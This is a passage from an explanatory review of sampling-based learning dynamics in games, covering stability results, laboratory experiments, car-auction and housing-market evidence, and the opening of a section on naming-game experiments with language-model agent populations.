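If g is also below 1/(k − 1), the rule becomes very simple. A newcomer cooperates exactly when she met more cooperators in her cooperative trials than in her defecting trials. Both counts come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the larger one, and

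dp/dt = ½·(1 − T(p)) − p,

where T(p) is the probability that they are equal. Ties go to defection, so cooperation always stays below 50 per cent. Arigapudi and colleagues prove that for every k above 1 there is exactly one stable state, that it lies between 28 and 50 per cent, and that the population reaches it from any start with both actions in use. The share cooperating is 28 per cent for k = 2, 33 per cent for k = 3 and about 41 per cent for k = 10.

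Cooperation also requires smaller stakes at higher values of k. If g and l are both 0.4, cooperation dies out with one trial but settles at 28 per cent with two and 33 per cent with three. With four or more, universal defection is stable again, because one lucky trial no longer makes up for three or more losses.

Arigapudi and colleagues compare this prediction with Mengel's metastudy of 29 laboratory sessions in which people met strangers. The average cooperation rate was 37 per cent, and it fell as l rose but did not depend on g. For two or three trials, the model predicts between 24 and 33 per cent cooperation if l is below 1/(k − 1), and none if l is above it. The trend fits, but the level fits less well than these figures suggest. The median l was 1, so at least half of the sessions were at or above the highest value at which cooperation is possible in the model. The model's average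 over all sessions should therefore be well below 33 per cent.

One lucky trial can outweigh many bad ones. In the traveler's dilemma, two people each claim an amount from 1 to 100. If the claims are equal, both receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower claim, plus 2 for the person who made it and minus 2 for the other. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 1. Suppose nearly everyone does so and a newcomer tries every claim 50 times. Claiming 1 earns her 50 in total. If one person she meets while claiming 100 also claims 100, she earns 100 from that meeting and loses 1 in each of the other 49, for a total of 51. Results in Sandholm and colleagues' paper imply that everyone claiming 1 is unstable with up to 50 trials of each claim and stable with 51 or more.

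### A test for any strict equilibrium

These examples all depend on whether one unusual partner can make a different action look best. Sandholm and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. A "supporter" raises the payoff of the new action when the newcomer tries it, as a cooperator does in the prisoner's dilemma. A "spoiler" lowers the payoff of the usual action when the newcomer tries it. Spoiling helps only the second-best action, since the newcomer turns to that action when the usual one does badly.

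Arigapudi and colleagues turn this into an exact test of whether a strict equilibrium in which everyone plays s is stable. An arrow runs from action i to action j if meeting one i-player is enough to make j do best in a newcomer's trials when everyone else plays s. The equilibrium is unstable if there is a group of actions, all different from s, in which every action receives an arrow from a member of the group, because these actions can then sustain one another. If no such group exists, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. The test holds when k is at least 2 or the game has at least three players, as long as no exact ties occur.

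In the exchange game, a single arrow isn't enough to make giving nothing unstable. With four trials of each action, giving nothing earns a total of 8 when nobody else gives. A newcomer who meets one partner giving two units while she tries giving one earns 7 + 3·1 = 10 from that action, so there is an arrow from "give 2" to "give 1". But no arrow leads to "give 2", because its total is only 6 even if she meets a partner who gives two units while trying it. The most generous players therefore die out first. "Give 1" has no arrow to itself, because meeting one partner who gives one unit brings its total only to 7, so it dies out next and giving nothing is stable.

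Sandholm and colleagues had already proved that some self-sustaining groups destabilize an equilibrium, and that an equilibrium is stable if the other actions can be ordered so that none helps itself or a later one. Some games meet neither condition, and the exact test determines whether an equilibrium is stable in those games. Unlike the exact test, the earlier results also cover people who try only some of the available actions.

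In two-player coordination games with zero payoff for a mismatch, the test implies that, for k of at least 2, convention b is unstable if k is below u and stable if k is above u. Newcomers who observe others leave b after seeing a once if k is at most u + 1, so b is somewhat more stable when newcomers try the actions themselves. With u = 1.2 and k = 2, observers abandon b as soon as anyone plays a, while newcomers who try each action twice return to b unless more than about 26 per cent of the population starts with a. If three or more players must all choose the same action to earn anything, every convention is stable, because one unusual partner is never enough for a match.

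When players try each action more times (a larger k), one partner is less likely to change the result of the comparison, so an equilibrium that is stable for some k of at least 2 is stable for every larger k. This pattern can fail at k = 1. With one trial of each action, a rare player appears on average in one decisive trial per stay, so she does no more than replace herself. With two trials of each action, she appears on average in two and can more than replace herself. Universal defection can therefore be stable for k = 1, unstable for k = 2 and stable again for large k.

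### Lasting mismatches with equal sample sizes

When newcomers observe others' actions, two opposed groups can sustain a mixture of actions only if sample sizes differ within a group. *Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Arigapudi and Heller, 2025) shows that payoff sampling can sustain a mixture even if everyone makes the same number of trials.

This example uses the bargaining game between buyers and sellers with g = l = 0.4. Insisting yields 1.4 if the other side gives way and 0 if it insists. Giving way yields 1 if the other side also gives way and 0.6 if it insists. The example assumes that nearly all sellers insist, nearly all buyers give way, and everyone has k = 2. The table compares two groups of newcomers, those who meet one unusual opponent when they try insisting and those who see one in a sample of two.

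| Newcomer | Total from insisting | Total from giving way | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyer who tries both actions** | 1.4 | 1.2 | Insists |
| **Buyer who observes two sellers** | 1.4 | 1.6 | Gives way |
| **Seller who tries both actions** | 1.4 | 2.0 | Gives way |
| **Seller who observes two buyers** | 1.4 | 1.6 | Gives way |

The difference comes from how buyers learn. A buyer who observes that a seller gives way realizes that giving way would also have gone better with that seller, whereas a buyer who only compares payoffs credits the whole success to her own insistence. Among players who try both actions, each rare seller who gives way therefore leads about two buyers to insist, and each of those buyers leads about two sellers to give way. The convention collapses, and so does the opposite one, because the game is symmetric between the two sides. When g = l, both conventions are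 unstable in this way only if k = 2 and g is above 1/3.

To find where the groups go instead, let p be the share of the other side that insists. A newcomer chooses to insist if both of her insisting trials met opponents who gave way. She also does so if one of them did and both of her give-way trials met opponents who insisted. This gives

w(p) = (1 − p)² + 2p³(1 − p).

The two groups settle where w(p) = p, with 42 per cent of each side insisting. Both sides insist in 18 per cent of meetings and both give way in 33 per cent. In either case the two sides are playing for different prices, so mismatches make up 51 per cent of meetings.

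The shape of w explains why this state is stable. In general, a newcomer insists if

(1 + g)·X − l·Y < g·k,

where X is the number of insisting opponents in her insisting trials and Y is the number in her give-way trials. Her choice thus depends on a weighted difference between two random counts. When p rises, X tends to rise, which counts against insisting, but Y tends to rise too, which counts in its favour. In the middle of the range the two effects partly cancel. Near the ends, one surprise in the insisting trials decides the matter. The curve for k = 2 therefore has a slope of −2 at both ends but only −0.5 at p = 0.5. At the mixture the slope is −0.69, so a disturbance that passes from one side to the other and back shrinks by about half. With observed actions, a curve needs two different sample sizes to have two steep stretches. Here a single sample size is enough.

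More trials make the averages more accurate and the response sharper. With g = l = 0.4 and five trials of each action, the slope at the mixture is about −1.07, and the groups move to one of the conventions. The mixture remains stable with more trials if the stakes are larger. In the June 2022 version of their working paper on hawk–dove games, Arigapudi and colleagues found that when g and l are close enough to 1, a mixture in which both sides insist equally often is stable for every common k from 2 to 19 and unstable for k = 20 or more. The size of the slope is then 0.62 for three trials, 0.84 for ten and 0.99 for nineteen. "Close enough" means above 1 − 1/k, not above 1/k as the working paper states. With k = 5 and g = l = 0.3, for example, the paper's condition holds, but the slope is about −1.5 and the mixture is unstable.

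With three or more trials and g = l, the conventions are also stable, so the outcome can depend on where the groups start. Under payoff sampling, about 40 per cent of the working paper's 360 combinations of payoffs and sample sizes led to the equal mixture from nearly every start, compared with 10 per cent when newcomers observed actions. About half led to a convention.

The result depends on newcomers ignoring what they learn about their opponents. A buyer who insists usually notices whether the seller gave way. If she also knows what each outcome is worth, she can work out what she would have earned by giving way to the same seller, and she can pool all 2k trials into one sample of sellers' behaviour. She then best responds to that sample, and with equal sample sizes the market settles on a convention. Payoff sampling better describes people who see only how well they did, such as a driver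 who knows how long the trip took but not which roads the others chose.

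## Laboratory experiments

The results so far depend on assumptions about how people choose. Some experiments test whether people act as if they had drawn a small sample of other people's choices. A few others vary how much people see and record whether groups then coordinate.

### How large a sample fits people's choices

Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games*, recruited 864 students in Bonn to play twelve games with two players and two actions each. The students were split into 108 independent groups of eight, with four people in each role. Each group played one game for 200 rounds, and students faced a randomly chosen opponent from their group in every round. After each round, students saw what their opponent had chosen and earned, but they couldn't take notes. They earned about €24 on average.

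In the first game, the row player chooses U or D and the column player chooses L or R. U earns the row player 10 against L and nothing against R, while D earns her 9 against L and 10 against R. The column player gets the rest of a fixed total. In the Nash equilibrium, the column player chooses L 91 per cent of the time, the only frequency that makes the row player indifferent between U and D. The students in the column role chose L only 69 per cent of the time.

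Small samples can explain the difference. Suppose each player observes 12 choices by the other side. A row player then chooses U only if at least 11 of them are L, and a column player chooses L only if at least 11 are D. Under these rules, play is in a steady state when row players choose U 9 per cent of the time and column players choose L 70 per cent.

| | Row player chooses U | Column player chooses L |
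|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium** | 9% | 91% |
| **Quantal response equilibrium** | 4% | 64% |
| **Samples of 7** | 6% | 66% |
| **Samples of 12** | 9% | 70% |
| **Observed** | 8% | 69% |

In a quantal response equilibrium, players know how often the other side chooses each action but make logit errors. The table uses the error level that fits all twelve games best, which corresponds to an η of about 0.95 points.

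Selten and Chmura chose a sample size of seven in advance, based on the psychologist George Miller's 1956 paper on the limits of short-term memory. They reported that seven also fitted best, and that sampling predicted choices better than quantal response. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011) found errors in these calculations in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*. After correcting the errors, they concluded that Nash equilibrium clearly fits worst and that the alternatives fit about equally well. The corrected sample size is 12, which Noti (2021) uses for the same data in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*.

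Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) accepted the corrections in a published reply but disputed that the models fitted equally well. Across all 108 groups, action sampling and payoff sampling both still fitted better than quantal response, though for action sampling the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

Brunner and colleagues also analysed older experiments, in which the best-fitting sample size varied widely. Arigapudi and colleagues summarize the results as samples of 3 to 12, in line with common estimates of short-term memory. Selten and colleagues report the same estimates as ranging from 1 to 12 for sampled actions and from 1 to 6 for sampled payoffs. They doubt that the extreme values mean much, since one of the older data sets has only eight independent groups. The best-fitting quantal response parameter varied at least as much, and in one data set it was zero,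 which means choosing at random.

These sample sizes describe how much information people seemed to use, which is less than they had. By the last round, each student in Bonn had seen 199 choices. The estimates use one sample size for everyone, so they can't show whether some students relied on three observations and others on fifty. Selten and Chmura tested the short-term memory of some of their students, which might have helped to answer this, but they didn't use the results in the paper.

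Another of their comparisons shows a weakness of the sampling rule. Each game in the first half of the set has a twin with different payoffs but the same best responses, so people who best respond to sampled actions should play both the same way. In the first game, row players chose U 8 per cent of the time and column players chose L 69 per cent of the time. In its twin, the figures were 14 and 56 per cent, a difference too large to be explained by chance differences between groups. Payoff sampling predicts a difference between these two games, but in the wrong direction.

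### Why games with only a mixed equilibrium say little about coordination

In each of the twelve games, one side wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match, like a goalkeeper and a striker in a penalty kick. The only equilibrium of such a game is mixed, so there is no convention to settle on.

Suppose column players start to choose L slightly more often. Row players respond by choosing U more often, which leads column players to choose L less often and partly cancels the original change. In a coordination game, the responses reinforce the change, so it can grow. In these games, the product of the two groups' response slopes is negative, so the mixture is stable in the large-population model whatever sample sizes people use. Lasting mixed play in these games is therefore not evidence about whether unequal sample sizes can sustain it in other games.

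The estimated sample sizes are still useful for models of coordination. In the earlier example of two opposed groups with u₁ = 20 and u₂ = 1/20, half of each group saw three people, the other half saw 1,000, and 65 per cent of meetings were mismatches. If the better-informed half sees 12 people instead, each group's response at the mixture has a slope of about 1.17, which makes the mixture unstable, and the groups reach a convention from almost every starting point. In this game, a split between the smallest and largest sample sizes that Arigapudi and colleagues mention would therefore not keep people mismatched. For the mismatches to persist, some people would need far more information than anyone is likely to hold in short-term memory.

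### Evidence on payoffs and beliefs

People who best respond to a sample of actions never choose a strictly dominated action. But in common-pool resource games, where each person decides how much to take from a shared resource such as a fishery, some subjects repeatedly choose such actions. Cárdenas, Mantilla and Sethi (2015), in *Stable Sampling Equilibrium in Common Pool Resource Games*, show that payoff sampling reproduces this behavior and two other features of the data, a single peak in the distribution of choices and lasting differences between people.

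Quantal response can match these features too, but only with a different error parameter for each game. When Cárdenas and colleagues used the same parameter for all the games, payoff sampling fitted better, even though it had no parameter to adjust. In *Efficiency and stability of sampling equilibrium in public goods games*, Mantilla, Sethi and Cárdenas compare explanations of how people contribute to a common fund. Theories based on generosity can explain departures from equilibrium that help the group but have trouble with similar departures that hurt it, whereas payoff sampling can account for both.

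People may also sample from their own uncertain beliefs. Wolff and Folli (2024) asked subjects what they expected others to do and compared the answers with their choices. When the experiment made subjects less certain, they more often chose an action that didn't fit their stated belief. In a further experiment, greater uncertainty also made the stated beliefs more random. The link between uncertainty and inconsistent choices remained after they controlled for how much a wrong choice would reduce a subject's payoff. This favours sampling over the explanation that people hold one fixed belief and merely make more errors when errors reduce their payoff less.

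### Mistakes in coordination games

Two experiments on coordination examined how often people depart from the best response to what others are currently doing. In Mäs and Nax (2016), *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, subjects played with their neighbours in a network. The vast majority of their choices were best responses. Departures were rarer when they meant giving up more payoff, as under logit choice, and their frequency also depended on recent payoffs in ways that suggest trial and error. Mäs and Nax found little sign that departures clustered in time or among neighbours.

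They did find that some people departed more often than others. Such differences can keep a mixture stable, but may need to be large. In the earlier example with u = 2.5, some agents made almost no errors while the rest made them regularly.

Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, studied a large population with two groups that preferred different conventions. Again, most choices were best responses to current play. But how often subjects departed from the best response depended only on its payoff, not on the payoff of the alternative they chose. Under logit choice, it would depend on both. If the best response pays 10, a logit chooser departs from it much more often when the alternative pays 9 than when the alternative pays 2, whereas Lim and Neary's result implies the same rate in both cases.

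The rate of departures differed between the two groups and fell over time. A mixture that depends on a steady rate of errors would therefore be hard to maintain with subjects like these. The falling rate is less of a problem for mixtures that depend on sample size, because newcomers with small samples choose the less common action without making an error in the choice itself.

### Better information and attempts to teach

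In *Inexact Information, Strategic Sophistication and Equilibrium Transition* (2022), Lyu, Li and Xu tested directly whether the accuracy of people's information changes which convention a group reaches. Groups repeatedly played a coordination game whose conventions ranked from worse to better for everyone. The information subjects received about what others were doing was right on average but imprecise, and it was more accurate in some groups than in others. The version of the study in Xu (2023), *Essays on Behavioral and Experimental Economics*, reports payoffs over 80 periods.

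The theory of Oyama and colleagues predicts that less accurate information should help such groups escape a bad convention, because seeing the better action just once can sway someone with a small sample. In the experiment, however, groups with more accurate information moved to better conventions more often.

Sampling still predicted about 80 per cent of individual choices, according to Arigapudi and colleagues. Most of the exceptions, especially early on, came from people who chose the best convention's action to lead others there, and they often succeeded. Lyu and colleagues found that more people did this when information was more accurate. When it was less accurate, subjects reacted more slowly to changes in what they saw, which delayed or prevented the move to a better convention.

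Teaching can raise a subject's total earnings. Suppose a match is worth 1 under the current convention and 2 under a better one. A subject who switches alone earns nothing until the others follow. Over 80 periods, she still earns more by switching if the whole group follows before period 40 and would never have moved without her. Newcomers in the sampling model don't make this calculation.

A rule that describes 80 per cent of choices can therefore still fail to predict the outcome if the other 20 per cent consistently deviate in the same direction. In Kreindler and Young's model, fully informed agents leave the weaker convention quickly, whatever the payoffs, once about 12 per cent of choices in that convention are errors.

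Arigapudi and colleagues expect sampling to do better where teaching is less attractive, either because the two sides disagree about which convention is best or because the group is larger. An experiment with more than 1,200 participants supports the prediction about group size. In *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment*, Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2020) compared groups of ten with larger groups, some of 80 or more, in a game modelled on a bank run. When the better outcome was risky enough, the behaviour of groups of ten poorly predicted that of the larger groups, which coordinated only on the worse outcome. This is consistent with a single person having less hope of leading a large group, though the experiment varied group size and not the amount of information.

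### Seeing more or fewer neighbours

Brocas and Carrillo (2025), in *Local Signals, Global Stakes*, varied how many other people's choices each subject could see. They placed 415 high-school students and 265 undergraduates in networks of 10, 15 or 20. In each of 16 rounds, one of two colours was correct. Sixty per cent of the subjects received a private hint pointing to the correct colour, and the rest received a hint pointing to the wrong one. Subjects then had 60 to 90 seconds to choose a colour and change it as often as they liked while watching their neighbours' choices. Everyone earned 50 cents if the whole network had the correct colour selected at the same moment, and nothing otherwise.

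In some rounds subjects had many neighbours and in others few. Having fewer neighbours made success less likely among the high-school students. In networks of ten with the misleading hints spread evenly, Brocas and Carrillo's regression implies that their success rate fell from 32 to 22 per cent. For undergraduates the fall was from 91 to 88 per cent, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Concentrating the misleading hints in one part of the network hurt undergraduates more. In networks of 20, they succeeded in 45 per cent of rounds with many neighbours and evenly spread hints, but in 5 per cent with few neighbours and concentrated hints.

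When a network failed to coordinate, the final split was usually close to even. Brocas and Carrillo describe how this can happen in a network of 20 where everyone sees three neighbours. Ten people choose red and ten choose blue. In each group, eight people see only their own colour, and the other two see two neighbours of their own colour and one of the other. Everyone sees a majority of her own colour, so anyone who follows the majority of her neighbours doesn't switch.

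Everyone in this example has the same number of observations, but the theorem that equal sample sizes lead to coordination doesn't apply because it assumes that each person draws a new random sample from the whole population. These subjects kept looking at the same three people, and fixed neighbours can preserve a split that random sampling would break up.

The game also differed from a standard coordination game because subjects earned nothing for agreeing on the wrong colour. If everyone nearby had chosen the same colour and the round continued, a subject could infer that something was wrong. Undergraduates acted on this more often than high-school students did. In networks of ten, the undergraduates all agreed on the wrong colour and then moved away from it in 32 per cent of rounds, and stayed on it in 1 per cent. For high-school students, the figures were 18 and 8 per cent.

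### Hawk–dove games in continuous time

In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (2011), Oprea, Henwood and Friedman tested whether two opposed groups settle on a convention at all. Their subjects played a hawk–dove game in continuous time, earning payoffs throughout each 120-second period. In a single population, play came close to the mixed equilibrium. When the same people were split into two populations that played only against each other, they moved clearly towards a convention in which one side insists and the other gives way.

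Both results agree with the theory for well-informed players, and Arigapudi and colleagues credit Oprea, Henwood and Friedman with the proof for two populations. The experiment therefore provides a baseline for studying unequal information, which can sustain mismatches only if it stops people from moving away from them as they otherwise do.

### A direct test of stable miscoordination

Arigapudi and colleagues propose an experiment in which some subjects are told how the whole population behaved and others see only what their own opponents did. The groups must start close to the mixture because the theory predicts that it is stable only against limited disturbances. A game such as the battle of the sexes would be suitable because it has no convention that is better for both sides and that some players could teach the others to adopt.

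The theory depends on differences between people in the same population, but neither of the experiments that varied information tested the effect of such differences. Lyu and colleagues gave everyone in a group equally accurate information, and Brocas and Carrillo changed the number of neighbours for the whole network at once.

With u₁ = 20, as in the example, the share of mismatches should stay near 65 per cent if half of each side sees three opponents and the other half sees everyone. Two control treatments, one where everyone sees three opponents and one where everyone sees the whole population, should end in a convention, but may take a while to do so. In the first, a small imbalance between the two sides doubles in slightly less than two revisions per person. In the second, each side at first moves further towards its own favourite, and mismatches rise to about 90 per cent of meetings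 before chance moves play towards one convention. In a short session, a slow start could therefore look like a stable mixture.

The groups must also be fairly large. At the mixture, about 46 per cent of the poorly informed members of group 2 play a, and the well-informed members all play b. With ten people on each side, five are poorly informed, and the chance that none of them plays a at any given moment is about 5 per cent. A well-informed member of group 1 who revises at that moment will switch to b, and play may start to move away from the mixture. With 20 people on each side, the chance is about 0.2 per cent. With only four, as in Selten and Chmura's groups, it is about 30 per cent.

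Opposed preferences remove the reason to teach but may give subjects another reason to look ahead. A subject might refuse to give in because she hopes the other side will give in first, which could cause mismatches even if everyone had the same information. The control treatments would help separate the effect of stubbornness from that of sampling, because stubbornness should appear in all three treatments, whereas the sampling model predicts lasting mismatches only where information is mixed.

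Arigapudi and colleagues suggest a different design to test the stronger prediction that groups leave both conventions and end up in a mixture from almost every start. The prediction requires some people to rely on a single observation. Subjects would play a different game each round, and before choosing they would see the current payoffs and a reminder of what their opponent did the last time they played that game. Many would probably go by the reminder alone, while a few would also remember earlier rounds. With u₁ = 5 and u₂ = 1/5, if half of each side used one observation and half used five, about 54 per cent of meetings should be mismatches, even if the groups started close to a convention. The experimenter wouldn't control how many subjects relied on the reminder alone, and would have to estimate that share from their choices.

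## Housing and used-car markets

Arigapudi and colleagues look outside the laboratory for lasting miscoordination in the markets for houses and used cars, where a buyer and a seller can each insist on a good price or give way. They say that in a real case, some traders must have far more experience than others, buyers and sellers must keep failing to coordinate, and many traders must choose actions that don't maximise their payoffs.

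The last condition distinguishes the model from ordinary hard bargaining. A seller who knows the market well may lose a deal by holding out for a higher price, but holding out can still be profitable on average. At the model's stable mixtures, people with small samples choose the worse action because they misjudge the other side.

All three conditions also have to hold in the same market, but Arigapudi and colleagues draw their evidence from different markets. The failed deals come from American car auctions, the costly choices from Dutch home sellers, and the measured difference between amateurs and professionals from Boston.

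### Failed deals at car auctions

Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, studied about 265,000 attempts to sell a car at six wholesale auction houses between January 2007 and March 2010. The buyers were used-car dealers. About half of the cars came from other dealers, and the rest from large sellers such as banks and rental companies.

The seller sets a secret reserve price, and dealers then bid for the car. If the highest bid falls below the reserve, the auction house phones the seller, who can accept the bid, walk away or ask for more. If she asks for more, the auction house phones the bidder, and the calls continue until someone accepts or gives up.

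About 119,000 attempts to sell dealers' cars reached this stage. Sellers accepted the highest bid at once in 65 per cent of them, walked away in 19 per cent and asked for more in 16 per cent. When a seller asked for more, the bidder walked away about two thirds of the time. In all, 32 per cent of these negotiations failed. Larsen's fitted model gives 35 per cent, the figure Arigapudi and colleagues cite.

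A failed deal is wasteful only if the car was worth more to the buyer than to the seller, and the records contain neither value. Larsen inferred the buyers' values from the bidding. A dealer should keep bidding until the price reaches what the car is worth to her, so the auction stops at roughly the second-highest value among the bidders. One can work out the distribution of buyers' values from many such prices and the number of bidders.

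Sellers' values are harder to infer. Larsen assumed that no seller accepts a bid below what the car is worth to her or walks away from a bid above that value. So the share of sellers who value the car at less than a given bid is at least the share who accept it and at most the share who either accept it or ask for more. For bids $1,000 below the amount predicted from a car's characteristics, these limits are 56 and 80 per cent. The limits differ because a seller who asks for more could value the car at more or less than the bid.

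With these limits, Larsen estimated that the buyer valued the car more than the seller did in 49 to 64 per cent of failed negotiations. The average loss per negotiation was between $422 and $1,139, or 17 to 23 per cent of the possible gains from trade. For cars from large sellers, the loss was 12 to 20 per cent of the possible gains. Arigapudi and colleagues give a single range of 15 to 20 per cent.

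### Why the deals fail

Private information is the standard explanation for such losses. Each trader knows only her own value for the car, and buyers have a reason to understate theirs while sellers have a reason to overstate theirs. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when the two sides' possible values overlap, no voluntary bargaining procedure can secure every worthwhile trade without outside money. Larsen calculated that the best possible procedure under this constraint would lose only $9 to $59 per negotiation, so most of the actual loss must have another source.

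Arigapudi and colleagues think miscoordination could play a part here. But Larsen says the other likely causes "all have roots in incomplete information", and that many of them might disappear if traders knew each other's values. The small figure of $9 to $59 is for an ideal procedure, not the one dealers use.

One of these causes is an inefficient equilibrium. Suppose sellers always either accept the highest bid or walk away, and buyers refuse any request for more. Neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, yet a trade fails whenever the seller's value lies between the bid and what the buyer would have paid. These traders have coordinated, but on an inefficient procedure. Larsen assumes that traders play some equilibrium, so the estimated losses are compatible with every trader choosing as well as she can given what she knows.

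Some bargaining failures also depend on the mediator who carries the offers. Larsen, Lu and Zhang, in *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, found that the best mediators in wholesale car negotiations were 22 per cent more likely to close a deal than the weakest.

If miscoordination does explain the losses, the relevant failure rate is 17 to 22 per cent of all negotiations, not 35 per cent, because the hawk–dove game covers only failures where both sides would have gained from a deal. If buyers and sellers insist equally often, 41 to 47 per cent of each side must be insisting, and both sides would give way in another 28 to 34 per cent of negotiations. The auction records can't be used to check this, because 84 per cent of negotiations ended with the seller's first response. When a seller accepts the highest bid at once, the records don't show whether the buyer would have paid more.

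The auctions fit the condition about experience least well, because everyone involved trades cars for a living, and Arigapudi and colleagues name used-car dealers as an example of people with large samples. A small dealer has presumably seen fewer negotiations than a rental company, and even a hundred observations can be too few in a lopsided enough game. But Larsen didn't measure how many negotiations each trader had seen. A high failure rate over three years also doesn't establish that the market would return to that rate after a disturbance.

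### Dutch sellers who ask too little

Home sellers are closer to the model's novices, since most people sell a home only a few times. Koster and Rouwendal (2024), in *Housing market discount rates*, used Dutch sales to study whether sellers ask for enough. A higher asking price tends to bring a higher sale price but a longer wait. Researchers can therefore use a seller's asking price to calculate her discount rate, the rate at which money loses value to her while she waits for it.

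In a discussion paper of the same title, Koster and Rouwendal (2021) set out the calculation. If a home is expected to sell for P after a wait of T years, it is worth P/(1 + rT) to a seller with discount rate r. Let e be the percentage by which the sale price rises when the asking price rises by 1 per cent, and let f be the percentage by which the wait lengthens. A seller who has chosen the best asking price for herself must then have

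r = e / (T·(f − e)).

An unusually attractive home can have a high asking price and still sell fast. To keep this from distorting their estimates of e and f, they compared sellers in the same neighbourhood and quarter who had bought at different times. Sellers whose homes had gained more value since purchase tended to ask for less, for reasons that have little to do with the home's quality.

One of their main estimates puts e at 0.81 and f at 7.8, with an average wait of about five months. Asking 1 per cent more for a €250,000 home would then raise the sale price by about €2,000 and delay the sale by 12 days. A seller who turns this down has a discount rate of about 28 per cent, so €100 a year from now is worth €78 to her today. Estimates in the discussion paper mostly range from 15 to 50 per cent, and the published article gives 25 to 35 per cent. All of these are far above ordinary interest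 rates.

Arigapudi and colleagues suggest that some of these sellers have seen only a few sales and set low prices by mistake. Koster and Rouwendal mostly point to the cost of waiting instead. Sellers who had already moved out had discount rates almost 8 percentage points higher than those of other sellers, perhaps because many were paying for two homes. The costs of keeping a home on the market account for an estimated 10 to 15 per cent of the discount rate.

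They also suggest that sellers are unfamiliar with the process, which sounds closer to the sampling model. But in the discussion paper, unfamiliarity matters because having so much wealth at stake is stressful, and sellers want the stress to end. A stressed seller would ask too little even if she knew exactly how buyers behave, whereas a seller with a small sample would ask for more once she saw better data. Many sellers may already have such data, because the sales in this study went through estate agents, who see far more sales than their clients do.

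The low prices are also too widespread to fit the model easily. In the earlier examples of two opposed groups, only a minority of each side gave in by mistake, but Koster and Rouwendal found that the average seller asks too little. They also estimated discount rates for sellers with different characteristics, and even the lowest was about 12 per cent.

A low asking price doesn't necessarily mean that the buyer and seller failed to coordinate. If the buyer insists on a low price and the seller accepts it, they have coordinated. If several buyers compete, the asking price may only be where the bidding starts. About 80 per cent of Dutch homes sold for more than the asking price in 2021, and 68 per cent still did in early 2025, according to *Overview of the Dutch property market in the first quarter of 2025* (2025) by NVM, the Dutch association of estate agents. However, Koster and Rouwendal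 allow for bidding wars in some of their estimates and still find a discount rate of about 33 per cent.

The closest thing to a failed deal in the Dutch data is a listing the seller withdraws. Sellers withdrew more than a quarter of listings during the housing crisis of 2009 to 2012, but almost none in the most recent years. These failures rise and fall with demand, so they don't look like a stable mixture.

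### Boston owners who faced a loss

Arigapudi and colleagues write that the Dutch data can't distinguish between types of seller, and they cite a study that does so, Genesove and Mayer's *Loss Aversion and Seller Behavior* (2001). It examined condominium sales in downtown Boston in the 1990s, when prices had fallen and many owners stood to get less than they had paid. These owners asked for more than other sellers did, by 25 to 35 per cent of the prospective loss. For example, an owner who had paid $200,000 for a flat that should now sell for $160,000 would ask for $10,000 to $14,000 more than a neighbour with the same flat and no loss. Such owners also took longer to sell, but their sale prices were higher by 3 to 18 per cent of the loss, or $1,200 to $7,200 in this example.

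The effect on asking prices was twice as large for owner-occupiers as for investors. This difference interests Arigapudi and colleagues because investors have usually seen more sales. But the groups differ in how strongly they respond to a loss, and the sampling model does not include the price a seller paid. In that model, two sellers who have seen the same buyers should behave alike, even if one bought at the top of the market. Loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one would value an equal gain, explains the pattern directly. Investors may be less prone to it because they never lived in the flat, or because they have learned from experience to ignore the purchase price. Neither reason requires them to know more about how buyers behave.

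If the Boston owners erred, they also did so in the opposite direction from the Dutch sellers. They waited longer and got more money, and they may have preferred that outcome.

### Data that would separate the explanations

None of these studies measured sample sizes. Larsen had no data on how many negotiations each dealer had seen, Koster and Rouwendal inferred discount rates from prices and waiting times, and Genesove and Mayer compared two groups that differ in many ways besides experience. But each explanation makes a different prediction about what a trader's choice depends on.

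| Explanation | What should change a trader's choice | Effect of accurate data on the other side's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Small samples** | How the few people she dealt with behaved | Large for novices |
| **Impatience** | The cost of waiting, such as a second mortgage | Small |
| **Loss aversion** | The price she paid | Small |
| **Private information** | Her own value for the car or home | Small if she already knows the market |

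The most direct test would follow individual traders from their first deal. Suppose two novice sellers have each met two buyers, and by chance the first seller's buyers both insisted while the second seller's both gave way. Under the sampling model, the first seller should be more likely than the second to give way in the next negotiation, and this difference should fade as both gain experience. The researcher would need data on every offer, including those in failed negotiations, and would have to account for what traders learn from agents and friends. Asking traders beforehand how they expect the other side to behave would help account for this outside information.

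Car auctions are a promising place for such a test, because a seller has little control over who makes the highest bid. Larsen's data are public, but the version from the NBER, an American economic research organisation, omits all personally identifying information. The test would require at least an anonymous code for each dealer that stays the same across cars.

The Dutch data could support a simpler comparison, between private landlords and owner-occupiers. Koster and Rouwendal matched many of the sales to the land registry and know the type of seller for those, contrary to what Arigapudi and colleagues write. When they kept only owner-occupiers, the estimated discount rate was 26 per cent instead of 28. They didn't report a separate estimate for private landlords, who made about 43,000 of the matched sales. If landlords ask for more than owner-occupiers with similar homes and similar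 costs of waiting, experience becomes a more plausible explanation.

A sales platform could run an experiment in which it shows a random selection of novices how often buyers have recently given way. If small samples cause the mistakes, these novices should choose better, while impatient or loss-averse sellers should change little. The platform could also inform different shares of novices in different cities to test whether mismatches persist only where enough traders remain poorly informed.

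## Populations of language-model agents with short memories

Memory is easier to study in agents that run on a large language model, the kind of text-generating program behind a chatbot, than in car dealers or home sellers. Researchers write each agent's memory into its prompt, so they know exactly what it was given before it chose, whereas nobody records how many past deals a dealer or seller remembers.

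### The naming game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 agents play a "naming game". Two randomly chosen agents each pick one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent's prompt contains an instruction to maximise its own points and a list of its last five meetings, with both players' choices and the payoff. The prompt describes a 100-round game against a single "Player 2" and doesn't mention a population, although the agent's partner changes at random.

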